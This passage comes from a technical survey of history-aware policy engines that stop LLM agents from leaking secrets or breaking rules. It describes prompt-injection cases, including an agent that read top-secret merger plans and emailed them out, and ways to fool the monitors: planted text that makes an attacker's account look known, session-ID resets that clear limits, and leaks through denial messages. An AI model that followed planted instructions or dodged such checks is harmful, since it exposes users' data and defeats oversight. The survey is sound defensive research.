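Secret(e) :- ToolResult(e, "read_file", "payments.conf").
// an event is secret if it depends on a secret event
Secret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Secret(d).
// deny a post that depends on a secret event
Deny(a) :- Actions(a), is_tool(a, "post"), Secret(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and the comma between conditions means "and". The second rule refers to itself, so it carries the label along a chain of any length. If the agent reads the file, writes a summary and posts the summary, the label reaches the post in two steps.

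Palumbo and colleagues argue that a chronological log can't replace the graph when several agents work at once. Suppose agent 1 reads the key at 9:00 and agent 2, which has had no contact with it, posts a build report at 9:02. In a shared log, the post comes after the read, so a rule based on order would deny it. In the graph, no arrows lead from the read to the post, so PCAS allows it. If agent 1 had sent agent 2 a message at 9:01, arrows would connect the two events, and PCAS would deny the post. Separate logs for each agent would not show that connection.

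The graph adds less with a single agent. PCAS treats each model output as dependent on every message in the model's context, as a coarse tracker does. The graph of one continuous conversation is therefore close to a line, and the three rules above would deny every post after the read. The graph separates the harmless post from the harmful one only if they come from different contexts.

PCAS guarantees that no call that breaks the written rules will run, as long as every relevant action passes through PCAS and the recorded facts are accurate. An attacker may try to forge those facts.

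### A leak made of permitted calls

In a laboratory test, Palumbo and colleagues document a leak like the one in example A. An agent running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from OpenAI, could list files, read them and send email. The files ranged from unclassified to top secret. The user asked the agent to email a summary of a document about another company's conflicts of interest. Instructions planted in that document led the agent to read top-secret merger plans and email them to an outside address.

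This happened in all five trials, although the agent's prompt told it not to send confidential data outside. The agent used only tools it had for its ordinary work. With PCAS, the plans never got out, and the agent still completed a harmless task every time, which was to email a colleague a summary of a quarterly report.

The researchers tried two kinds of rule. One compares security clearances, so an agent with top-secret clearance can't email anyone with a lower one. The other blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. The second rule leaves the agent more freedom, since the agent can still send outsiders a message that depends on only one of the two. But it wouldn't stop an agent from emailing the merger plans to an outsider by mistake if the agent hadn't read anything untrusted.

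Five trials with a small model are too few to estimate how often a current agent would fall for such an attack. They do show that the rule stops the email when the model has already followed the planted instructions.

### PCAS in customer service and drug research

The other PCAS tests mostly concern required steps rather than secrets. Palumbo and colleagues translated the airline and shop rulebooks in τ²-bench into Datalog and ran three models on 164 tasks, four times each. The agents had the written rulebook in their prompts whether or not PCAS was used.

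| Agent model | Airline tasks completed: without / with PCAS | Shop tasks completed: without / with PCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% / 86.0% | 88.4% / 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% / 77.5% | 82.9% / 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% / 81.0% | 87.5% / 87.3% |

The improvement comes from tasks in which PCAS blocked something. PCAS denied at least one call in the four trials for 33 combinations of an airline task and a model. The success rate on these was 39% without PCAS and 70% with it. On the other 117 combinations, it was 85% with or without PCAS. As with Agent-C, a denial with an explanation often helped the agent correct its mistake.

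Task completion doesn't fully measure compliance here because the benchmark mainly grades the final state of the database. In 17 shop trials without PCAS, agents broke the rulebook by looking up products before verifying the customer's identity, yet 13 of those trials got full marks.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026), which presents a competing system, cites PCAS as raising compliance from 48% to 93% across frontier models. Those figures come from an older version of the PCAS paper and are not in the current one.

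A test with MALADE, a group of five agents that look for links between drugs and health problems, used more of the graph. One agent searches a US government database of drug labels, and the policy required it to get approval first. The approval had to be in that agent's own history for its current assignment. A rule that looked for any earlier approval in a shared log would have accepted one meant for another assignment. The agents made 40 unapproved searches in 15 runs without PCAS, and none in 15 runs with it. They answered the drug question correctly in every run.

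### Checking the argument instead of the context

Palumbo and colleagues also compared coarse and fine rules directly, by running AgentDojo with GPT-4o under two policies enforced in PCAS. The coarse policy is the FIDES policy without the planner that hides data. The fine policy checks the provenance of individual arguments, so an agent that has read untrusted text may still act if the important arguments came from elsewhere.

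Under the fine policy, the destination of a message has to appear in the user's request or in records that the organisation trusts. The user also has to have asked for that kind of action, such as a deletion. The target of the action has to come from the user or the organisation's records, or match a criterion in the request.

If the user asks the agent to "delete the largest file", for example, the request doesn't name the file. PCAS works out from the file list which file is the largest and allows only that deletion. With this rule alone, the agent could delete one file after another, because a fresh list after each deletion would have a new largest file. A further rule therefore denies the deletion if any list in the context shows a different largest file.

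The table shows averages over five rounds. In every round, the software repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results, which by itself makes attacks less successful.

| Policy | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| coarse: label of the whole context | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
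| fine: provenance of each argument | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

The two policies stopped attacks about equally well, but agents completed almost twice as many tasks under the fine one. This is the best evidence here that coarse labels block many safe calls. Even with the fine policy, agents that were not under attack completed about a quarter fewer tasks than they did with no policy. The attacks that still succeeded under both policies only changed the agent's final answer, for instance to recommend the attacker's hotel, and giving an answer takes no tool call.

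The fine policy relies partly on searching for text, which is safer for this purpose than for finding leaks. The engine denies the call if it can't find the destination in the user's request, so a failed search at worst blocks a legitimate call. An engine that searches posts for the key allows a post when it finds no match, so a disguised key gets through.

Example A needs more than these provenance rules. They check where the data goes, and the user may well have named the team's channel as a destination. An agent could then post the key there without breaking the destination rule, so the key also needs a secrecy label.

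### Shared files and shared memory

An agent can also pass on a secret by writing it to a file that another agent reads later, as Brewer and Nash's consultants could. Unless the label stays with the file or the graph has an arrow from the write to the read, the second agent's tracker treats the secret as ordinary text. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a missing arrow prevents the policy from taking that part of the history into account, while an unnecessary one only causes more denials.

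A shared memory creates the same route without deliberate copying. OpenClaw, the personal assistant from the inbox incident, can serve several people through different chat services while keeping one memory for all of them. Palumbo and colleagues point out that health details from a private conversation could come up when the user's manager asks about a meeting.

The solution splits the assistant into four agents with separate files, which can exchange information only through a tool that PCAS controls. For example, the manager's agent asks when the user, Alex, is free, and the private agent's first answer mentions doctor's appointments and stress at work. A language model checks whether the answer gives reasons for Alex's availability, as a rule requires, and PCAS blocks the answer because it does. The private agent then rewrites the rejected text without going back to its memory, and gives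 only the free and busy times.

In this check, a language model decides whether to lower a label. Palumbo and colleagues note that the model can miss a cleverly worded medical detail, and they have not measured how often that happens under attack. Another of their rules requires a vice president's approval before a client gets data about an unreleased product. Rephrasing the answer doesn't get around that rule, but the rule provides no way to check what the answer contains.

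Labels also don't capture information that an agent reveals by choosing one harmless action over another. Costa and colleagues don't try to prevent this because a full guarantee would require forbidding almost every public action after the agent has read a secret, which they consider too restrictive.

### What a denial reveals

A denial can leak information too. Suppose an agent under an attacker's influence tries to read a colleague's salary record, and the engine denies the call with the explanation that personnel records are confidential. The denial reveals that the record exists, and the agent can pass that on to an outsider. By trying many names, it could find out which records exist and which of them the organisation protects.

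Chinaei's system, ARM, records each denial in its graph and links it to the agent's next tool call. ARM also denies a call linked to a denial in this way. It can't determine whether the denial influenced the model, so it uses closeness in time as a substitute. Chinaei acknowledges that this can block harmless calls and miss a leak that takes several steps.

He tested ARM on three scenarios he had constructed by hand. In the first, the engine denies the agent access to a protected file, and the agent then reveals that the file exists. In the second, the agent passes text from an untrusted email through a formatting tool before sending it on. In the third, the agent uses an untrusted email address from a contact record whose other fields are trusted. ARM blocked all three, while a simpler check that only tested whether a value had appeared earlier in the session blocked none.

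Chinaei chose the scenarios to isolate three features that the simpler check lacks, so the result shows that the features work as designed, but not how often ARM would block legitimate work. It could do so often, because agents routinely recover from a denial with their next call. In the MALADE test, PCAS denied 40 database searches, and the agents responded by requesting the approval they lacked. A rule that blocks whatever follows a denial would have blocked those requests too.

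An engine could instead reveal less by leaving out the reason for a denial, but agents use the reason to correct themselves. In the airline test, PCAS denied at least one call in 68 trials and explained each denial. The agents still completed the task in 52 of those trials.

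## Which history counts, and whether it can be trusted

A history-aware policy can use only the history it receives. If an agent reads an API key in one session and posts it in another, an engine that checks each session separately allows the post. The history also has to be accurate, because an attacker who can add false entries to it can change the engine's decision.

### Session, agent, user or resource

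An administrator can keep a separate history for each session, agent, user or resource. In example B, the mass deletion, this choice matters more than the limit. Suppose the limit is 1,000 deletions a day, and Ann and Ben each run two agents on the same customer database. Each agent opens five sessions a day.

| The engine keeps one count for each | Separate counts | Most deletions in a day |
|---|---|---|
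| session | 20 | 20,000 |
| agent | 4 | 4,000 |
| user | 2 | 2,000 |
| database | 1 | 1,000 |

A history can be too wide. In example A, if the engine keeps one history per user and one of Ann's agents reads the key once, the engine blocks posts by both, even if the other agent never had the key. For secrets, the history should cover everything the data can reach, such as the model's context and any files or memory that agents share. Covering more than this only adds false blocks.

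### Sessions in AWS's product

AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes a system in which the customer decides which events count as part of the same history. The customer's application creates a session ID and sends it with each request to the gateway, and the engine considers only events recorded under that ID. If the engine has any temporal policy, a request without an ID fails, so leaving out the ID doesn't get around the rules.

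| The application creates a new ID for each | Effect |
|---|---|
| conversation | AWS recommends starting with this; limits reset with every conversation |
| task, such as processing one order | rules cover one job, but the application must track which calls belong to it |
| user | limits cover all the user's conversations, but unrelated tasks share a history |
| request | temporal rules have no history to check |

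A request carries only one session ID, so all the temporal rules that apply to it use the same boundary. An administrator who wants a deletion limit per user and a secrecy rule per task has to compromise or enforce one of them elsewhere.

The gateway combines the session ID with the caller's login identity, so Ben can't get into Ann's history by sending her ID. On a gateway without logins, everyone who sends the same session ID shares one history, so one caller's transfers count toward another's limit. AWS calls temporal policies on such gateways "advisory only".

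History also isn't shared between AWS accounts or Regions (geographic groups of data centres). A company with its payment system in one account and its customer database in another can't write a temporal rule that covers both. Within one account and Region, AWS's own components pass the session ID along in a signed token. If a request goes through other software, that software must forward the token. Otherwise, the temporal policies don't control the calls that follow.

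### What happens when the history is empty

A new session starts with an empty history. AWS therefore warns that a limit on calls per session is "not a security control against a determined caller", who can reset the count by changing the session ID. Running totals kept per session can be reset the same way.

The caller that sets the ID may be the application rather than the model. If so, and if the agent runs on AWS's hosting service, the signed token carries the ID through the agent's tool calls and the agent can't alter it. A hijacked model then can't reset its own count by changing the ID. But a user can reset it by opening a new conversation, if the application creates an ID for each one. An agent that can run its own code and get hold of a login token might also be able to call the gateway directly under a new ID.

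An empty history makes some rules stricter and others looser. The transfer rule in example C requires an earlier lookup, so in a new session the engine denies every transfer until the agent looks up the account again. The rule in example A forbids posts after a read, so in a new session the engine returns to the Clean state and allows posts again. This is dangerous if the model still has the key in its context. An application that changes the session ID should also clear the agent's context and any notes the agent has saved.

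Changing a rule also resets the history. When an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy, AWS ends the engine's open sessions because their recorded history no longer matches the rules. The next request under an old session ID fails, and the application has to start a new session. If an administrator lowers a deletion limit because one agent is deleting too much, every agent's count restarts from zero.

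*Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (2026) studies how to avoid such resets by converting a monitor's stored state into the state it would have had if the new policy had applied from the beginning. This is possible only if the monitor kept enough information. If it stored only whether the agent had read the key file, nobody can work out how many records the agent deleted.

### Work divided among several agents

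When several agents share a job, each agent's trace can look harmless. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes a bank with an information barrier between an advisory agent and a trading agent. The advisory agent reads confidential data about a pending deal, then delegates a task to the trading agent. When the trading agent replies, the advisory agent may hold information from both sides of the barrier, although neither agent broke a rule by itself.

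The paper proposes that the policy engine keep a shared ledger for all agents. For each task, the ledger would record the most sensitive data read so far, the barriers that apply, and which agent delegated work to which. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) likens a monitor that watches each agent separately to one that checks single messages, since neither has the whole sequence. If one agent hands out the work, its trace contains every request it sent, so that trace is the natural one to monitor. But a request shows only what the other agent was asked to do, so applying a policy on tool calls still requires the other agents' traces.

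Separate histories can also cause false blocks. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points to cases where one agent checks a precondition and another acts on it. If one agent looks up the account in example C and a second makes the transfer, an engine that keeps a separate history for each agent finds no lookup in the second agent's history and denies a correct payment.

A company's departments may not want to put all their data in a central record. In *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, Wu and Gong (2026) propose a design without one. In their example, a research agent reports internally that it has fixed a bug in "Titan", the code name of a secret project. A marketing agent then mentions the fix in an email to customers. The marketing agent cannot know that the name is secret, because only the research department has that information.

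In their design, each agent has a separate checker that handles its messages and tool calls. The research agent's checker attaches a signed label to the report. Before the marketing agent can send the email, its checker asks the research department's checker whether the information may leave the company, and gets only a yes or no.

Wu and Gong tested this on 200 scenarios they wrote, 160 of which contained a violation. The system scored 0.95 on F1, a measure that combines the share of violations found with the share of alarms that are correct. Without the labels, the score fell to 0.53. This supports passing labels between agents, though a system built around labels was likely to do badly without them.

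The score of 0.95 is less impressive than it looks, because four fifths of the scenarios are violations and a system that blocked everything would score 0.89. GPT-5.4, judging single actions without the other departments' information, found 74% of the violations and blocked none of the harmless scenarios. The labels raised the share found to 96%, but the published rates imply that the system using them also blocked about 11 of the 40 harmless scenarios.

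### Counting at the database

In example B, the simplest shared record is often a counter in the database. It counts every record deleted, whichever agent, user, session or tool made the deletion, including records the database removed automatically along with others. A new session ID doesn't reset it, and the database can check and update the count in one step, so parallel calls can't pass the check using an outdated count.

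A resource can also hold facts that no agent's trace contains. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies calls that look appropriate given the conversation but break a rule because of such a fact. For example, an agent might share an employees-only document with a contractor when nothing it has read shows the restriction. The system that stores the document can check for the restriction, but an engine that relies on the agent's history can't.

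But a database can record only part of an agent's work. If people and agents share a database account, the database can't distinguish a planned clear-out from a runaway agent. It also can't add up harm across systems. An agent that deletes 900 records from each of ten databases stays under a limit of 1,000 in each one but deletes 9,000 in total. In example A, the file system can record the read and the chat service can record the post, but neither has both events. A counter at the resource therefore works for detecting harm to that resource, but detecting harm from combinations of different tools requires a history at the gateway.

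### Replaying recorded attacks

A history with the right boundary may still lack the facts a rule needs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well history-aware rules work on the traces that security researchers already publish.

They used recorded runs from existing benchmarks rather than running agents themselves. They converted the tool calls into events and checked the events against rules in temporal logic, mainly with MonPoly, the monitor that Basin and colleagues used for bank withdrawals. They then compared the alarms with the benchmarks' own labels.

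They used AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o without any defence. Of these runs, 6,680 included an attack, which succeeded in 1,931, and another 123 were benign. They also used STAC, a dataset of 483 recorded attack chains.

The five generic rules each require an earlier approval before the agent does something risky:

- deletes, cancels or otherwise destroys something
- switches off a protection
- pays or transfers money
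- sends, shares or uploads data
- changes a setting or operates a device.

The software assigned tools to these classes by looking for words in their names, such as "delete" or "transfer".

| Recorded runs | Flagged by at least one rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| STAC, attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| AgentDojo, benign runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

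The last figure comes from only 123 benign runs, so its 95% confidence interval is 22% to 38%. The STAC figure is unlikely to result from a software fault, because two other monitoring programs also flagged 347 chains. On AgentDojo, the first alarm came before the final harmful call in 52% of the successful attacks and at that call in another 18%, so an engine that blocked flagged calls could have intervened in time in those cases.

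But these results provide little evidence about the value of memory. None of the AgentDojo traces contains an approval, so the exception "unless approved earlier" never applied, and each rule flagged every call of its type. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

On the banking tasks, the generic rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign runs, because users ask a banking agent to move money just as attackers do. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but too imprecise for blocking calls.

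The rules did much worse on R-Judge, a set of agent records labeled safe or unsafe. They flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. In most of the unsafe records, the harm is in the meaning of a text, such as bad advice, which a rule about the order of calls can't detect.

### Why the approvals are missing

The user in AgentDojo sends only one message, at the start, so the agent can't propose an action and wait for an answer. Better record-keeping therefore wouldn't have added approvals to the AgentDojo traces.

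To check whether approvals are always this rare, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, the customer service test that Agent-C also used. Customers in τ-bench write an average of seven messages per run, and the rulebook requires the agent to ask before it changes anything. The customer gave explicit permission before such a change in 52.5% of the runs, compared with 0.6% in STAC. But τ-bench has no labels for attacks, so the researchers couldn't use it to measure how many attacks the rules would catch. Testing approval rules properly would require a benchmark with both attacks and a user who can refuse permission.

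Software can also misidentify approvals in a trace. The first version treated any tool name containing "ack", for "acknowledge", as an approval, so a call to `invite_user_to_slack` counted as permission for everything that followed. After the researchers fixed this and a similar error with tools that only read data, the software flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, up from 61.6%, and 29.3% of benign runs, down from 31.7%.

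They disclose that they made these corrections after seeing results. They also labelled 54 tools by hand and reran the test with those labels. The rules then flagged 79.9% of successful attacks and 43.9% of benign runs, so more accurate labels increased both detections and false alarms.

### Rules about particular values

Kekatos and colleagues also tested two rules that do depend on the history. The payment rule flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data. The email rule flags a message only if its recipient has not appeared earlier in a structured field of a tool result, such as the participants of a calendar entry. An attacker's account number or address usually appears only in the running text of an email, so the rules still treat it as new.

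| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| any outgoing data | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

The payment rule cut false alarms by almost half and missed about a tenth of the attacks that the generic rule had caught. Memory should bring this kind of improvement, because the verdict on the same transfer now depends on what the agent read before. However, the differences amount to only five banking runs and two office runs.

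The researchers therefore pooled benign runs from all the models in AgentDojo's records. The payment rule cleared 75 of 700 runs that the generic rule had flagged, and the email rule cleared 37 of 1,376. They report that these reductions are highly significant and that no run changed in the other direction, which was impossible because each specific rule flags only a subset of what the generic rule flags. The size of the reductions, about 11 percentage points for payments and under 3 for emails, is more informative.

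The difference is smaller when all five rules are used together. Across the four AgentDojo suites, replacing the two generic conditions with the specific ones lowered the share of benign runs flagged only from 29.0% to 24.2%, because the remaining generic rules still raised alarms. The replacement had little effect on detection.

### Text planted in the history

The payment rule accepts a payee whose name or number appeared earlier in the trace, but some of the trace is text written by outsiders. The researchers planted text that made the attacker's account or address look like a known contact, then reran the rules on the attacks the rules had previously flagged. The payment rule passed 94% of them, and the email rule passed 99%. The test involved no language model, so the planted text affected only the monitor.

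They then counted a value as known only if it came from the response to a lookup that the agent itself had made, so text that merely resembled a record no longer qualified. With this change, none of the planted texts worked, and the rules flagged as many attacks and as many benign runs in this test as before.

In traces without planted text, the weak and strong versions of each rule gave identical results. An administrator who tests a policy only on ordinary work therefore can't tell which version they have.

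AWS's rule for example C already requires the account number to appear in a successful response from a named lookup tool, so an email that contains the number doesn't satisfy it. Both systems are still vulnerable if an attacker can get the agent to look up the attacker's own account, or can tamper with the data that the lookup returns, because the account then counts as known. Kekatos and colleagues suggest three further conditions: a trusted contact must have existed before the session, an approval must name the exact payee and amount, and a new payee needs explicit confirmation. They couldn't test these because the traces lack the necessary fields.

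### What a trace has to record

Kekatos and colleagues propose a record with twelve fields for each event. The table groups them by purpose.

| Kind of information | Fields | What a rule can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| time and session | timestamp, session ID | applying time windows and grouping calls |
| who acted | actor | keeping separate limits for agents or users |
| what the call did | tool, action, object, recipient | matching a call to the right file or payee |
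| where the data came from | source, trust domain | ignoring planted text |
| permission | approval ID | tying a call to one particular approval |
| effect | state before, state after | checking what actually changed |

The benchmarks already record some of this. The researchers could identify the recipient in 39% of the AgentDojo runs and the object, such as a file, in 36%. But none of the three attack benchmarks records real times or the state before and after a call, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test rules with time windows. On these logs, MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after the user's consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. This confirms that MonPoly handles time correctly, but not that such rules would catch real attacks.

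*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes a different record, designed for several agents. This record names the sending and receiving agents and includes how sensitive the data is, where it came from, and whether anyone has verified it. The twelve-field record has no separate field for sensitivity. Example A needs one because the rule depends on the key being identified as secret.

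The events in AWS's product contain the caller, the gateway, the session, a request ID, the arguments and, after a successful call, the results. They have no separate fields for approvals, trust or the state before and after the call. A rule can still require an approval by checking for a successful call to an approval tool, as in the share-sale example.

Whether the trace can be trusted also depends on who fills in its fields. In Kamath and colleagues' system, for instance, the agent itself records the customer's consent. An approval is better evidence if the system where a person clicks "approve" writes it to the trace and the agent cannot access that system. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee for FORGE (first called PCAS) also depends on accurate records.

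## What history-aware policies cost

Unlike a per-call rule, a history-aware policy needs a record of past activity, which someone has to store, search before each call and keep safe. Its rules are also harder to write and check. False blocks are another drawback, as with the coarse labels that deny harmless posts or the generic approval rules that flagged 29.3% of benign AgentDojo runs.

### How much the engine has to remember

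The simplest policy for example A, the leaked API key, needs one bit of memory. A set of past events without their order, which Fong calls a "shallow history", takes more. This is enough for example C, the payment to the wrong account, if the set includes the account numbers that lookups returned. The engine only has to check whether the destination is in the set. The set grows with the number of distinct events, so a thousand lookups of the same account take no more space than one.

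A set of past events is not enough when their order matters. Palumbo and colleagues tried PCAS, their graph-based engine, on Copilot Chat, a coding assistant in Microsoft's VS Code editor. Their policy stops the agent from publishing code unless a security scan has passed since the last edit. If the agent scans first and edits afterwards, the set contains the same two events as it would if the agent had edited first. For a single agent, one bit is enough to track this, if the engine can clear it. Every edit switches the bit on, a passing scan switches it off, and the agent may publish only while it is off.

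Example B, the mass deletion, needs a counter, because a set would hold 500 identical deletions only once. A total of up to 50,000 fits in 16 bits. An exact sliding window takes far more space, because the engine must store the time and amount of each call in the window. At one call per second, a 24-hour window contains 86,400 calls. The engine could instead keep a subtotal for each five-minute period, or about 288 numbers. If it counts the oldest period in full until all of it has left the window, the total may be slightly too high but never too low.

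To enforce some policies, an engine has to keep the log itself. Sapien, the engine by Tiffany and colleagues, stores the complete results of calls because its checks are ordinary Python functions, which may use any part of a result. Its prototype also keeps the sequence of calls. After filling a gap in a policy, it rebuilds the automaton and replays the earlier calls to work out how far the agent has got. PCAS keeps its graph of events in memory and on disk, and each parallel process that evaluates its rules has its own copy.

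| What the engine keeps | Running example it can handle | What it can't determine |
|---|---|---|
| one bit | A, by blocking every post after the read | whether a post contains the key |
| a set of past events | C, if the set includes the returned account numbers | order and repetition |
| a counter | B | which data an agent read or sent |
| a full log with results | all three, and A more precisely if the log tracks where data came from | anything that happened outside the recorded calls |

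### How interleaved tasks multiply the states

The number of states in an automaton can grow quickly even without a long log. Sapien lets an agent mix the steps of independent subtasks in any order. Suppose each subtask can be not started, searched or finished. The automaton needs a state for every combination, so $k$ subtasks require $3^k$ states. Five subtasks require 243 states, and ten require 59,049.

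This is already the compact way to write such a policy. If each of five subtasks is a search followed by an action, the ten steps can occur in $10!/2^5 = 113{,}400$ different orders, and a policy that listed them all would be unusable. An engine could avoid building the 243 states by recording each subtask's progress separately, which takes only five small numbers.

Even with separate records, the number of possibilities the engine tracks can also grow when searches could belong to more than one subtask. If all five subtasks begin with an unrestricted search of the same inbox, then after five searches the engine may have to track 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible ways to match the searches to the subtasks.

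This growth hasn't yet been a problem for Sapien. Tiffany and colleagues measured less than a millisecond per step for checks that don't involve a language model, but their benchmarks consist of single user requests. An assistant that handled a whole day's requests under one policy would have many more subtasks open at once.

### What a check before deployment can prove

Cedar's automated analysis covers every possible request, and AWS gives a worked example in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*. A photo-sharing service has one rule, which lets users view and comment on their own photos and on anyone's public images. A developer splits it into three rules that are easier to read:

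- owners may view and comment on their own photos
- everyone may view and comment on image files
- nobody may view or comment on private files.

The analysis shows that the three rules are less permissive than the old one, even though they look equivalent. This is because the third rule also locks owners out of their own private photos. After the developer makes the third rule an exception to the second, the analysis proves that the old and new versions allow exactly the same requests.

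The comparison has four possible results: the new rules are equivalent to the old ones, more permissive, less permissive, or more permissive for some requests and less for others. The same tool finds `permit` rules that have no effect, either because another rule already allows everything they allow or because a `forbid` rule cancels them. AWS has machine-checked proofs that the translation from Cedar into mathematical formulas is correct. If the analysis confirms a property, no request violates it, and if it reports a violation, at least one real request causes it.

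The analysis could prove that no rule lets John refund $500 or more in one call, but it can't show that the rules are wise or that a series of smaller refunds is harmless.

InfoQ reports that a set of policies can no longer be formally analysed once it contains temporal conditions, and that AWS gives this as its reason for making Dogwood a separate language instead of extending Cedar. Testing is a poor substitute because the number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. Ignoring arguments, an agent with ten tools has ten single calls to test, but 100,000 sequences of five calls.

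An administrator can keep some of the benefit of the analysis by using temporal conditions only in `forbid` rules. These rules can only remove permissions, so anything the analysis proves impossible under the plain rules stays impossible when they are added. But a proof that the plain rules allow every legitimate refund no longer holds if a temporal rule may deny some of those refunds. Temporal `permit` rules can also invalidate proofs that something is impossible, since they can allow calls that the plain rules denied.

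A policy can have memory and still be analyzable. A program can compare two finite automata over all sequences by following both at once and looking for a point where their results differ. For two versions of the two-state rule in example A, it would examine at most four pairs of states. Analysis becomes difficult because of features that practical languages add, such as stored values, time windows and sums.

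Designers can choose how much analysis to give up for more expressive policies. According to Tiffany and colleagues, languages designed for analysis can compare stored values only for equality, while Sapien gives up analysis so that its policies can run any Python check. Palumbo and colleagues use Datalog, which falls between the two. A program can check a PCAS policy for contradictions and redundant rules before deployment, but it may miss some when rules refer to themselves, as do the rules that pass a secrecy label along a chain of events.

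### How much time the checks take

The table gives average times for agents without and with each system. The models, tasks and computers differ, so the rows show what affected the time each system added, not which system is fastest.

| System and test | Without | With | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapien, Toolathlon | 548 s per task | 679 s | 108 long tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash, a new policy for each task |
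| Sapien, AgentDojo | 12–62 s per task | 66–144 s | 97 short tasks, range over four models |
| PCAS, airline service | 67.1 s per trial | 70.7 s | 50 tasks, three models, four trials each |
| PCAS, shop service | 63.8 s per trial | 63.6 s | 114 tasks, same models and number of trials |
| PCAS, drug research | 59.4 s per trial | 67.3 s | 15 trials, five cooperating agents on GPT-4.1 |
| PCAS, AgentDojo, fine rules | 5.9 s per run | 7.7 s | 5,230 runs, most of them under attack, GPT-4o |
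| PCAS, AgentDojo, coarse rules | 5.9 s per run | 10.2 s | same runs |
| VIGIL, recorded runs | not applicable | 4.4 s of checking per trace | 152 traces, server with 16 logical processors |

Evaluating the rules takes almost none of this time. With 32 agents running at once, PCAS reached a typical decision in 0.19 milliseconds, or 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side. Most of the delay comes from language models. Some systems use them to write the policy, and all agents need them to recover from a denial.

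Writing the policy is the larger source of delay in Sapien. On Toolathlon it took 148 seconds per task, more than the overall increase of 131 seconds, because other parts of the run got shorter. On tasks that agents completed both with and without a policy, the policy reduced the number of model calls by about a fifth. Tiffany and colleagues think the policy's stages guide the agent through the task. AgentDojo's tasks take only a few steps, so the policy could save little time, and writing it accounted for about two thirds of the total time. A user who asks an assistant to send one short email would notice a minute's wait before the assistant starts.

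Denials add time because the model has to propose another call. On Toolathlon, each new proposal took 7 to 11 seconds, depending on the model, and Sapien blocked about two calls per task. Denials also help explain why PCAS's coarse rules added more than twice as much time on AgentDojo as its fine ones, even though both used the same engine. With the fine rules, the mean time rose by 30% but the median by only about 6%, so most runs were hardly affected and a minority took much longer.

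Most of VIGIL's 4.4 seconds goes to one model call that translates the written instructions into formal rules. The solver takes 0.27 seconds. Li and colleagues consider the overhead acceptable because a typical shell command takes a coding agent four to six seconds. That comparison works if the system translates the instructions once. Repeating the translation before each of 20 calls would add nearly a minute and a half, so a live deployment would have to reuse the translated rules, as Li and colleagues propose.

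When a call is rejected under Agent-C, the text the model has already produced is wasted, and the model needs time to write a replacement. Kamath and colleagues limit the solver's work by having it build on its earlier results instead of starting over at every step.

Longer histories may slow down the checks. InfoQ reports that evaluation time in Dogwood can depend on the length of the event log. PCAS doesn't yet reuse earlier results when it evaluates its rules, and Palumbo and colleagues expect that reusing them would help with long sessions. Administrators of AWS's product can monitor the time spent on temporal rules as a separate metric.

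A rule can also slow an agent down by forcing it to work in sequence. If a transfer requires a completed lookup, the agent must wait for the engine to record the lookup's `response`, which AWS says happens once the action completes. An agent that sends both calls together is denied the transfer, even though the lookup succeeds a moment later.

### Limits and upkeep in AWS's product

AWS allows 25 temporal policies per engine and three temporal operators per policy, and no condition can look back more than 24 hours. These limits are more than enough for a payment agent with a few rules, but tight for a detailed rulebook. Kang and colleagues counted 29 history-dependent requirements in their simulated airline's rulebook, so one policy for each would exceed the quota. Mutual exclusion uses up the quota even faster, because AWS's pattern needs one rule in each direction for each pair of tools.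 Six mutually exclusive tools would need 30 rules.

The 24-hour limit affects approvals as well as totals. If a manager approves a clear-out on Friday afternoon, a rule can't use that approval on Monday morning. The administrator has to ask the manager to approve it again or store the approval in another system that the deletion tool can check.

Changing a temporal policy also disrupts work in progress because AWS ends every open session on that engine, even for agents whose tools the new rule doesn't cover. An agent that has collected two of three required approvals loses both, so people may have to approve the same action twice. Administrators therefore have a reason to hold small corrections until a quiet hour, which leaves known faults in place longer.

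The history needs protection too, because it contains much of what the agent has seen. In example A, the `response` event for the read includes the configuration file, so the log kept to prevent a leak may hold another copy of the API key. The log in example C contains customers' account numbers. If a rule only checks whether two account numbers match, the engine could store them as keyed hashes, which can't be matched to the original numbers without a secret key, but a rule that sums amounts still needs the actual amounts.

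Organisations that want to run Dogwood themselves have more to build. InfoQ reports that AWS provides the open-source interpreter for exploring the language, not for production. A production system needs trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage, strict separation between customers, and a policy on how long to keep the log. Temporal rules in AWS's product never use events more than a day old, but someone investigating an incident may need the log months later.

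### Mistakes that look like correct rules

One of AWS's examples is a cool-down, which stops an agent from repeating a transfer within a minute of the last one. It is a `forbid` rule with this condition:

```
when temporal {
  // within the last minute
  formerly within 1m
  // a transfer has succeeded
  AgentCore::Action::"FundsTarget___transfer_funds"::response{
    eventResource: resource
  }
};
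```

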